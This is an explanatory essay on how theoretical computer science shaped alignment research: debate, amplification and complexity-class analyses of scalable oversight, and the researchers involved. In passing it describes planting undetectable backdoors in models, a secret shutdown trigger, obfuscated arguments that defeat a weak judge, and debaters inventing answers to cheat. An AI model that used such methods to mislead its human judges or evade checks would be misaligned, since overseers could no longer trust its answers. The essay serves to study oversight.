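# How theoretical computer science entered AI alignment research, and what it changed

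## What do complexity theory, cryptography and learning theory study?

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do with limited resources. Complexity theorists ask how much time, memory or communication a problem needs. Cryptographers use hard problems to keep secrets and prevent forgery. Learning theorists ask how many examples and how much computation a machine needs to predict new cases. AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their designers and users intend. Since 2018, some alignment researchers have borrowed heavily from all three fields.

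A problem of supervision drew theoretical computer scientists to alignment research. Developers train AI systems partly by having people rate their outputs and making highly rated behaviour more common. This works only if the raters can tell good work from bad. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, and deciding what is right takes human judgement. Paying experts to read the whole document closely for a single rating would cost far too much, but a rater who skims will reward drafts that merely look right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to give accurate training feedback on tasks that human supervisors cannot judge directly.

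Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, state the problem formally. Let $f$ be the function that assigns to each situation $x$ the answer or action $y$ that people really want, and suppose that an AI can compute $f$ but people cannot. People then need a way to train a model to compute $f$ and a way to check that it does. Most of the theory concerns the checking, where there is good reason for hope because checking is often much easier than doing. No human Go player can tell the program AlphaZero which move to make, but it is easy to work out who won a finished game, and that was enough to train AlphaZero to superhuman play.

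### Finding an answer and checking one

The standard example of this gap is satisfiability. Take three variables, each either true or false, and this formula:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z) and (not x or y or not z)

The question is whether some setting of the variables makes every bracket true. Setting x to true and both y and z to false works. The brackets that contain a plain "x" are true, "not y" makes the second bracket true, and "not z" makes the last one true. This assignment is called a certificate, and anyone who receives it can confirm the answer in one pass through the formula without knowing how the sender found it.

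Finding a setting that makes the formula true by trying every possibility quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow only eight settings, but a hundred allow about 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every formula.

It is harder to certify that a formula has no solution than to certify that it has one. If we add the four other brackets that three variables allow, the three with exactly one "not" and the one with three, then each of the eight settings makes exactly one bracket false. The formula now has no solution, so someone who knows this has no working setting to show a sceptic. With three variables, the sceptic can check all eight settings. A hundred variables have far too many settings to check, and nobody knows a kind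 of short certificate that always works.

### What can convince a verifier?

Complexity theorists describe this as an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited, trusted verifier. In alignment research, the prover is usually an AI system and the verifier, or judge, is usually a human. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover, whatever strategy it uses, must be able to convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability.

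The verifier is usually limited to polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length $n$, such as $n^2$. Exponential growth, such as $2^n$, counts as infeasible. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, admits that this distinction is crude, since an algorithm with $1.00000001^n$ steps would be faster in practice than one with $n^{10000}$. But the distinction has matched practical experience often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it.

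A complexity class is the set of problems that can be solved within a given limit on time, memory or interaction. Four complexity classes are relevant to this report.

| Class | What convinces a polynomial-time verifier | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| P | No help at all: the verifier works out the answer alone | Does this assignment satisfy this formula? |
| NP | One certificate of polynomial length | Does this formula have a satisfying assignment? |
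| PSPACE | A long conversation with one prover, with random questions | Can the first player force a win in this game of limited length? |
| NEXP | Questions to two provers who cannot talk to each other | Does an exponentially long formula, which a short program describes, have a satisfying assignment? |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long. Neither definition mentions interaction, and it was a surprise that a weak verifier could check answers to problems in these classes by asking questions. Adi Shamir completed the proof for PSPACE, a result that theorists write as IP = PSPACE, and László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the corresponding result for NEXP.

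Interaction helps because the verifier can set random tests that a prover is unlikely to keep passing if the claim is false. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to her, and a prover insists that one is red and the other green. No written message can prove this to her. But she can put the balls behind her back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, bring them out and ask the prover whether she did. If the colours differ, the prover can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million. The proof of IP = PSPACE also relies on random tests. The verifier rewrites the problem as algebra and checks the prover's claims at random points, where a false claim almost always turns out wrong.

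The rewriting works only if the verifier has an exact definition of the problem, and nobody has one for human judgement, such as a lawyer's assessment of a contract. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that people can question but not inspect. Formally, it is a function from strings of $l$ bits to a single bit; a machine writes down a question and receives the answer in one step. NP with an oracle contains the problems whose solutions a verifier could confirm with polynomially many questions to the box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this arguably the most important case for safety. In it, an AI proposes a plan and argues for it at length, and people could in principle check the argument step by step if they had the time. IP = PSPACE is false once computations may consult such a box (in technical terms, it does not relativise). This is one reason alignment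 researchers turned to debate, where two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP. They have not proved that NP is larger than P, or even that PSPACE is larger than P, though nearly all of them believe both. In November 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP that theorists had long regarded as an easier problem to solve first. A day later Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that P≠NP.

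### Hardness that nobody has proved

Cryptographers need problems that stay hard for an attacker. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps by the school method, while the fastest method Aaronson could cite for factoring an $n$-digit number into primes takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$. Much of the internet's security has rested on that gap, though nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Cryptographers instead prove that anyone who could break a given scheme could also solve a particular problem, and they assume that the problem is hard. A proof of P≠NP would not be enough to justify that assumption, since as far as anyone knows, P and NP could differ without any secure cryptography existing.

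Computational indistinguishability is the notion that alignment researchers have borrowed most directly. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string. With a 128-bit seed and a 1,000-bit output, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible strings, so its output is far from truly random, and an observer with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed. The generator is good if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random strings. Every such test must accept both kinds of string with almost equal probability, and the gap between the two probabilities must shrink faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer. Theorists use "undetectable" in the same sense for a backdoor, which is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs. They mean that the change is there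 but no efficient test finds it.

Several assumptions of this kind were refuted or weakened in the autumn of 2026. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a popular conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three entries per bracket, as in the formula above. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on $n$ variables, for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, his blog with Bill Gasarch, that the many results researchers had derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

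Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and they underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic found a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which several new US standards use. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations even at the smallest standard settings, so it breaks nothing today. But if designers scaled up the standards in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than they had believed. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet.

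Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that confidence in an assumption should come from its withstanding rigorous scrutiny, not from an absence of attacks. If a theorem's assumption turns out to be false, the theorem remains true but becomes useless, so it matters which assumption the proof uses in any alignment result with a cryptographic premise.

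### Learning from examples

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard theory of learning from random examples. Suppose a gauge shows whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a machine runs safely when the reading lies between two unknown limits. The learner sees random readings, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and picks any range that fits them all. There are 500,500 possible ranges. How many examples does the learner need to be 99% sure of picking a range that is right on at least 99% of future readings?

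A range that is wrong on more than 1% of readings has less than a 0.99 chance of fitting one random example, and less than $0.99^m$ of fitting $m$ of them. The chance that any bad range at all survives is therefore below $500{,}500 \times 0.99^m$. In general, for a class of $|H|$ candidate rules, an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

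which here comes to 1,773 examples. Because of the logarithm, large classes are cheap. A gauge with a million marks allows about a million times as many ranges, and the learner needs only 3,155 examples.

If the limits can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many ranges and the formula no longer applies. The number of examples needed depends instead on how many different ways the rules can label a set of points. With two points, a range can cover both, neither, or either one alone. With three, no range covers the outer two and misses the middle one. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, so for ranges it is 2. A class of VC dimension $d$ needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d/\varepsilon$. If $d$ is infinite, then for some distributions of data no finite number is enough.

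All of this assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, which is the theory's most important assumption for alignment. If the true safe range is 200 to 700 but every training reading lies between 400 and 1,000, the rule "safe from 1 to 700" fits all the examples and never errs on readings like them. If the machine is then moved to a place where readings from 1 to 400 are equally likely, the rule is wrong almost half the time. More data from the old source would not have helped. Aaronson regards this assumption as the theory's most serious drawback. PAC theory does not guarantee that an AI system that has learned to behave well on its training data will behave well on new kinds of input, let alone on inputs that an adversary picks.

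VC dimension also measures only how many examples a learner needs, not how much computation it takes to find a rule that fits them. If cryptography is possible, some things can't be learned efficiently however much data there is. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that for some natural problems, such as inferring the grammar of a simple language from sample sentences, a fast learning method would also break RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. Pseudorandom functions are also impossible to learn efficiently, because a learner that could predict their values from examples could tell them apart from random functions, which by definition no efficient method can do.

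### Worst cases and typical cases

When theorists call satisfiability hard, they mean that no known method is fast on every formula. This is a claim about the worst case, so most formulas that people care about could still be easy, and many are. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), also by Fortnow, notes that software now solves, or comes close to solving, many practical instances of problems in this family, so a proof of hardness has become a starting point for finding other approaches rather than a reason to give up.

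Cryptography needs problems that are hard for typical, randomly chosen keys, so problems that are hard only in the worst case are not enough. Learning also concerns typical cases, because the data come from a distribution, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes how difficult it has been to derive the hardness of learning from worst-case assumptions. Lechner and colleagues apply the distinction between worst and typical cases to AI itself. They doubt that any AI, however capable, will solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as every problem in NP). Where an AI seems to do so, as with AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, they attribute this to its having learned something about the instances found in nature.

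A worst-case guarantee is strong because it covers every input, including one that an adversary has chosen. Proving that no such guarantee is possible is a weak result, since it shows only that some bad input exists, and that input may never turn up.

Input size raises a similar difficulty, because most of these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new satisfiability algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

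## Who brought these ideas into alignment research, and when?

Complexity theory came into alignment research mainly through Paul Christiano, who trained as a theorist. At MIT he was a student of Scott Aaronson's, and his course project grew into a joint paper on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that the laws of physics make impossible to copy. He then studied under Umesh Vazirani, Aaronson's former adviser, in Berkeley's theory group and worked on AI safety part-time. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy spoke with him about AI risk while he was still a student (*Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California*, 2015). According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP, he completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then did alignment research at OpenAI.

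In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson called Christiano largely responsible for bringing the intuitions of complexity theory into AI safety. He added that he was following his student, the reverse of what usually happens. Aaronson is not a neutral source, since he taught Christiano and was his co-author, but Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Christiano at OpenAI, remembers the same order of events.

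### Amplification

In early 2016 Christiano described a thought experiment in which a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore hand part of a hard question to what is in effect a copy of himself, which can hand parts of its own question to further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Amplification is the plan to train an AI system that approximates it.

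Suppose someone asks Hugh whether the first player can force a win in some board game. He lists the legal moves and, for each one, asks a copy of himself whether the opponent could then force a win. If the answer is "no" for at least one move, the first player can win. Each copy does the same thing one move further into the game, until the game is over and the winner is obvious. No copy has to do more than read a few answers. But if there are ten legal moves at every turn and the game lasts twenty turns, the copies together examine $10^{20}$ final positions.

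Complexity theorists know this structure well. A computer could work through the tree of questions one branch at a time, remembering only the branch it was on, which would take an enormous amount of time but little memory. A person who does a polynomial amount of work can answer any question in PSPACE if copies consult copies to polynomial depth and no copy makes a mistake.

Nobody can run such a tree, so developers would have to build up to it in rounds. A person starts with a weak assistant and answers questions by splitting them up and passing the pieces to it. The developers then train a new assistant to give the person's final answers directly. The person uses the new assistant in the next round, on harder questions, and each round adds roughly one layer to the tree. People see only a tiny part of the tree. Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate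 with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that the hope is for the assistant to generalise from that part to the rest.

Irving doubted that people would split questions up well enough. He gave the example of a group assessing a job candidate, in which nobody wants to be racist. They break the decision into sensible sub-questions, but none of them thinks to ask whether the name on the résumé is affecting their judgement. The bias then gets into every answer, and further splitting doesn't remove it. Christiano and another researcher, Andreas Stuhlmüller, leaned towards having people first ask how to approach a question. Someone choosing a holiday would begin with "What would be a good way to decide where to go?" Irving thought this could turn into a mess of questions about questions, and wanted a method that could start from a choice between specific places, such as "Bali or Alaska".

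### From amplification to debate

Irving had a Stanford doctorate in computer science but was not a complexity theorist. He had worked on computational physics and on films at Pixar and Weta Digital, and had then trained neural networks to prove theorems at Google Brain. He told Reed in a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that when he arrived at OpenAI in 2017, Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language to break reasoning into parts.

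By his own account, Irving reached debate by thinking about amplification, talking to Christiano and watching AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He had been imagining a model that answers a question, a second module that explains the answer, a third that explains the explanation, and so on, which seemed to him absurdly complicated. He also feared that any system forced to spell out its reasoning would be too slow to compete with systems that didn't have to. But AlphaGo searched explicitly through possible moves, both when it played and when it trained, and still became the strongest player in the world. If the second module instead looked for flaws in the answer, and the third looked for flaws in those criticisms, the process became a game in which one side wins exactly when the other loses, and machine learning was very good at such games.

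Irving used the tree of sub-questions to relate amplification to debate. Amplification answers every sub-question, whereas a debate follows a single path. At each step the opponent picks the sub-answer most likely to be false, and the argument continues from there. If strong opponents never reach a false sub-answer by any path, the whole tree is sound. This assumes the opponents are strong enough to find the error. Irving's own counterexample was a debate about whether black swans exist, in which the world has only one and the debater who needs it can't find it.

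Irving, Christiano and Amodei published the proposal in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. The abstract draws the analogy with complexity theory, stating that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. OpenAI did not need to look for a theorist because one of the three was already one.

OpenAI's debate researchers looked for people who understood human judges. Irving said in 2019 that nobody on the project had experience of running experiments on people, and he was working with Amanda Askell on a paper about why AI safety needed social scientists. He also hired Beth Barnes, who, as Filan (2021) noted, had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist. *Writeup* lists Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang as the main researchers on a team called "Reflection-Humans" in the second half of 2019. The team studied how people could get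 correct answers from experts in fields they did not know. Barnes's experiments, in which people debated physics puzzles, revealed one of the main theoretical problems with debate, the obfuscated argument. This is a false argument with so many steps that neither side can find the faulty one.

By 2021 Irving, Dario Amodei and Christiano, who wrote the debate paper together, had gone to different organizations. Irving had moved to DeepMind, Amodei had co-founded Anthropic, and Christiano had left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. In *AMA*, an online question session that April, Christiano said he had left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. Two years earlier he had told Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, that many theoretical problems can either be solved within a hundred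 years or be proved impossible. If so, a theorist has good reason to work on the hardest version of a problem that might still have a solution.

ARC also began to give problems to outside researchers. It was looking for checkable but non-rigorous explanations of what neural networks do, and it phrased some of the obstacles as conjectures that a complexity theorist could work on without knowing much about AI. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, describes a paper he wrote with an undergraduate, John Dunbar, as groundwork for one of Christiano's conjectures. Eric Neyman, a friend and collaborator of Aaronson's at ARC, gave him a second problem. ARC also offers ten-week research visits, advertised especially to graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

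### Kosoy's separate start

Vanessa Kosoy approached alignment through learning theory. She published a research agenda in the summer of 2018, within months of the debate paper. Unlike that paper, her agenda concerned what could be guaranteed about an agent that has to learn how the world works while acting in it. Like Christiano, she was already working on alignment and turned to theory because the problem seemed to need it.

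Aaronson had said that he might study how much an agent can learn when a wrong query could kill it. In June 2022, a reader signing as "Vanessa", evidently Kosoy, replied in the comments under his blog post that she had been thinking about this for a while and had no answer she especially liked. She explained that the difficulty is partly computational. If no mistake is fatal, an agent with a finite list of worlds it might be in can pick one at random, in proportion to how likely each now seems, act as if that world were the real one, and update on what happens. This method, called Thompson sampling, is fast and does well in the long run. But if some mistakes are permanent, the agent can't rely on trying things out, and even approximating the best long-run behaviour is NP-hard.

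She proposed a partial solution in which the agent starts with behaviour it already knows to be safe and uses it to gradually discover more safe actions. The drawback is that such an agent never takes a long-term risk, even one well worth taking.

### The cryptographers

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs, the exchanges between a prover and a verifier on which debate is modelled. In 2022 Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided some standard cryptographic problems are hard.

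In this work, cryptographers asked a question from their own field, what a dishonest supplier could do without being caught, and they did not draw on amplification or debate. Aaronson, a former MIT colleague of Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, connected it to an old discussion in alignment. In an interview with Filan (2023), he said that the four had been thinking of backdoors as something a bad actor might insert, and suggested that developers could use one as an off switch. They would train a powerful model to shut down when it received a secret input, which the model could not find by examining its own weights. Aaronson expected planting and detecting backdoors to become a large part of cryptography, and proposed calling the subject "neurocryptography".

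Later contacts came through a few people who already knew each other. Aaronson worked on watermarking, which means hiding a statistical signal in a model's text so that its maker can recognise it. This work drew in Zamir, a co-author of the backdoor paper; Miranda Christ of Columbia; and Sam Gunn, a former undergraduate at Aaronson's university. Christ and Gunn, with Neekon Vafa, then found technical problems in the backdoor paper.

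### OpenAI recruits a complexity theorist

Aaronson had known since about 2005 about the people who worried about AI risk, but had kept his distance. He told Filan that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, and that alignment had long had neither. Without one of them, he said, researchers have nothing outside their own heads to show them when an idea is wrong. By 2022 he had changed his mind, partly because researchers could now test systems such as GPT-3 and partly because Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a theory. He compared its state to the web in 1992.

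Readers of Aaronson's blog asked what would get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that might have an answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. Aaronson was sceptical at first, because he was a quantum computing theorist who had studied AI for only a year or two as a graduate student. In June 2022 he announced that he was taking a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work for OpenAI, mostly from home.

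He spent the week before his announcement meeting safety researchers around San Francisco, and found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They wanted to know whether the field's most famous theorems could help a weak but trustworthy verifier force a much stronger AI to tell the truth. Besides IP = PSPACE and the result for two separated provers, they asked about the PCP theorem ("probabilistically checkable proofs"). It states that any certificate for an NP problem can be rewritten, at modest extra length, so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen bits will probably notice if the claim is false. This is attractive for scalable oversight because a person who could not read a million-line argument might be able to check it in a few places and still trust the result.

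Aaronson answered at the time that the theorems might help on some level, but that more work was needed. In the 2025 talk he said that most of the difficulty of alignment may lie in turning "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into an exact mathematical definition. When the alignment team recruited him, it was most excited about debate, which leaves the final judgement to a person.

When OpenAI hired Aaronson, a theorist, it had no precise problem for him. His announcement listed three candidates: learning in dangerous environments, the complexity of explaining a network's output, and the checking of strong agents by weak ones. His best-known work there, the watermarking scheme, was on none of these. He liked it because he could prove things about it without understanding what went on inside the model. In November 2022, he presented his view of the whole field to a student club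 in Austin (Aaronson 2022, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*).

The appointment, initially for one year, lasted from 2022 to 2024, according to Aaronson's curriculum vitae (2024). Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who were most responsible for recruiting him, both resigned before it ended. Aaronson reported in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was dividing their Superalignment team among other teams.

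### DeepMind and the AI Security Institute

At Google DeepMind, the theorists and the debate researchers were colleagues. Irving, who had led the teams that built the company's first large language models, published the doubly-efficient debate paper in 2023 with Jonah Brown-Cohen, a complexity theorist, and Georgios Piliouras, who works on game theory. The paper addressed a gap in the 2018 result, which had allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. The question came from alignment research, where Irving had been one of the first to pose it, and his co-authors brought tools he had lacked.

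By 2024 Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. He joined mainly for policy reasons, telling Reed that governments would have to take part in any coordinated response to AI and needed advice based on technical knowledge. The post also let him recruit. Marshall, a member of AISI's alignment team, now applies complexity theory to debate. His doctorate at Leiden included quantum complexity theory, and he had worked with Barnes on a training programme for safety researchers.

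The AI Security Institute's call for grant applications, *The Alignment Project*, also explicitly invited researchers from other fields, including people new to alignment. Irving argued that the world had not yet treated alignment as a problem worthy of its best researchers, so some important ideas might be fairly easy to find. He thought the most valuable skill theorists could bring was inventing good definitions. Complexity theory particularly appealed to him because it studies how parties with little computing power relate to parties with a great deal.

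On 29 October 2025, three years after OpenAI had approached him, Aaronson spoke by video at an alignment workshop held by AISI. By then he had his own group in Austin, and he used the talk to advertise for doctoral students and postdocs. He also asked the audience for problems to work on, saying he wanted the group to be "a sort of theory consulting shop" for alignment researchers.

Irving left AISI in 2026 to move back to the United States for family reasons. That June, he and several colleagues from AISI's alignment team founded a new organisation with researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They launched it as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving announced that a friend's start-up already had that name, and it became Resolution. Pirate Wires (2026) reported a $160 million commitment in July from Coefficient Giving, the new name of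 the grant-maker that had interviewed Christiano when he was a student.

The founders of Resolution wrote that alignment had no large organisation devoted mainly to theory, although they praised ARC and other small groups. They planned to combine complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and ARC's style of explanation in one organisation. Part of their argument was that if separate groups share ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, those ideas will have very few chances to combine.

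## How could a weak judge check a far stronger system?

Debate, as Irving and colleagues defined it in 2018, is a game between two AI systems, which can be copies of one model. Each answers the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge could simply be told to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and developers train each system to maximise its own chance of winning. After training, developers can use a model's opening answer without running the debate.

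Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses, and the judge decides without hearing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather in February. Alice also loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii, because Bali was already a good enough reply to her opening answer. This rule makes sense for debaters who have looked ahead, as chess players do, and opened with the answer they can best defend, though it would be strange for two people trying to learn from each other.

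Whether debate rewards honesty depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not in others, and it fails for obfuscated arguments. If it holds, they hoped that well-trained debaters would both tell the truth as convincingly as they could. Debaters can also show the judge small parts of something too large to examine in full, such as one region of an enormous photograph or one passage of a hundred-page report. But the judge must be able to trust that the part is genuine. A debate over whether a coin landed heads, for example, isn't useful if the coin stays hidden, because the judge has no evidence to check.

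### Why perfect play reaches PSPACE

To find out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that both debaters play perfectly. The game then matches a kind of logical formula. Take this one:

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\exists z:\ (x \text{ or } y)\ \text{and}\ (y \text{ or } z)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not } y \text{ or not } z)$$

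In words, there is an $x$ such that for every $y$ there is a $z$ that makes all three brackets true. Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Alice picks $x$, Bob picks $y$, Alice picks $z$, and then the judge checks the brackets. Alice has to set $x$ to true, because otherwise Bob sets $y$ to false and the first bracket fails. She then sets $z$ to the opposite of Bob's $y$, which makes the other two brackets true. She can always win, so the formula is true.

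The order of the moves matters. If Alice had to pick $z$ before Bob picked $y$, Bob could copy her choice and make one of the last two brackets false. Bob would therefore win with perfect play, so the formula that begins $\exists x\,\exists z\,\forall y$ is false.

Each "there is" is a move for Alice and each "for every" is a move for Bob. With no moves, the judge works out the answer alone, and the game covers only P. If Alice makes a single move, she gives the judge a certificate to check, and the game covers NP. Irving and colleagues compared this to ordinary training from human ratings, in which a person has to recognise a good answer but need not be able to produce one. Letting Bob reply gives the class $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$, which contains questions like "is there a plan that no objection defeats?". Each extra move takes the game one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and if the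 number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE.

The proof in the 2018 paper takes only a few lines, because it uses a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of this alternating kind. A rough version of the argument for that theorem starts with a machine that has 1,000 bits of memory. It has at most $2^{1000}$ possible states, so it either stops within $2^{1000}$ steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims that it stops and answers "yes", and she tells the judge exactly what is in its memory halfway through the run. If her claim is false, at least one half of the run does not go as she says, and Bob picks that half. Alice then describes its midpoint, Bob picks a half again, and after 1,000 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

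The same halving works for counting. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice says there are 169, she has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and at least one of those counts will be wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and after about ten halvings they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. For the primes below $2^{100}$, the debate takes 100 halvings, and the judge only has to do some addition and test one number. The fastest counting method Irving and colleagues could cite takes about $2^{50}$ steps.

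The judge does little work in these games, but the debaters may have to do an enormous amount. Bob can pick the false half only if he knows what happens in it, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later pointed out that an honest debater might have to simulate exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues did not expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE and called the comparison an analogy. They concluded from it that human feedback need not set the limit on what a well-supervised system can do. In principle, the limit could come from the models and how well developers can train them.

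### A league table of proposals

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, applied the same test to other proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed that the human can solve every problem in P but nothing harder, that the models have unlimited power, and that the human can consult them during training. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy for giving feedback under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. Hubinger's proofs give lower bounds, so a proposal may reach further than he showed. He soon raised several of the entries himself in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, which gives this list:

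| Class | Proposals that reach it with optimal models |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP (problems solvable in exponential time) | Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (problems that some program always answers correctly, however long it takes) | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

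In recursive reward modelling, people rate an AI system's outputs with help from other AI systems trained in the same way. In market making, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and a second model earns rewards for arguments that change the prediction. Training is complete when no argument can change the prediction.

Hubinger extended amplification from PSPACE to EXP by letting the chain of questions become exponentially long while keeping each question short. Suppose a person wants to know what a program is doing after $2^{100}$ steps. She can work it out from the model's answers about the program's state and the contents of a few nearby memory cells one step earlier. Those answers depend in the same way on the step before, and so on back to the start. The number $2^{100}$ has only 31 digits, so every question fits on a line, and nobody has to write down the whole memory.

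Pointers also remove the limit on size. A pointer works like a web link, so a short question can refer to a text of any length, and the person opens only the parts she needs. This is how amplification and market making reach R. No real computer has unlimited storage, though, so the practical advantage is unclear.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020, deals with a way of cheating in ordinary debate. A typical NEXP question concerns a formula that has perhaps $2^{100}$ brackets but can be described by a short program. Alice claims to know a setting of the variables that makes every bracket true, but the setting is much too long to show anyone. Bob can name a bracket and ask for the values of its three variables. Alice can then make up values that make that bracket true, and she would have made up different ones if he had named another bracket with the same variables.

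Cross-examination lets Bob ask each question to a separate copy of Alice that has not seen his other questions. The copies don't know which bracket he is checking, so Alice has to choose one value for each variable in advance. If the formula has no solution, her values make at least one bracket false, and Bob shows the judge that bracket.

This ranking may have little bearing on models that developers can build. One commenter on Hubinger's catalogue argued that nobody can build a machine that efficiently solves problems outside P, yet a perfectly trained model under most of these proposals would solve such problems. If P and PSPACE differ, nobody can build that model. The safety arguments for these proposals are about perfectly trained models, so they don't establish that any model developers could build is safe.

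Hubinger agreed with the gist of this but didn't think it was necessarily bad news for the proposals. He thought it meant researchers also need guarantees that hold for imperfectly trained models. He suggested reading the proofs as something like analogies that help compare the proposals' theoretical power.

Another commenter pointed out that P is a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten brackets, although satisfiability is NP-complete, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. The commenter also found the original debate proof more convincing than Hubinger's proofs. In Hubinger's proofs, people simulate a computer step by step, which nobody expects them to do in practice, whereas in the debate proof two sides narrow down a disagreement, which is how debate is meant to work. This seems right, so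 even if EXP is a larger class than PSPACE, as theorists believe, that is not much reason to prefer amplification to debate.

### Why human judgement calls for two provers

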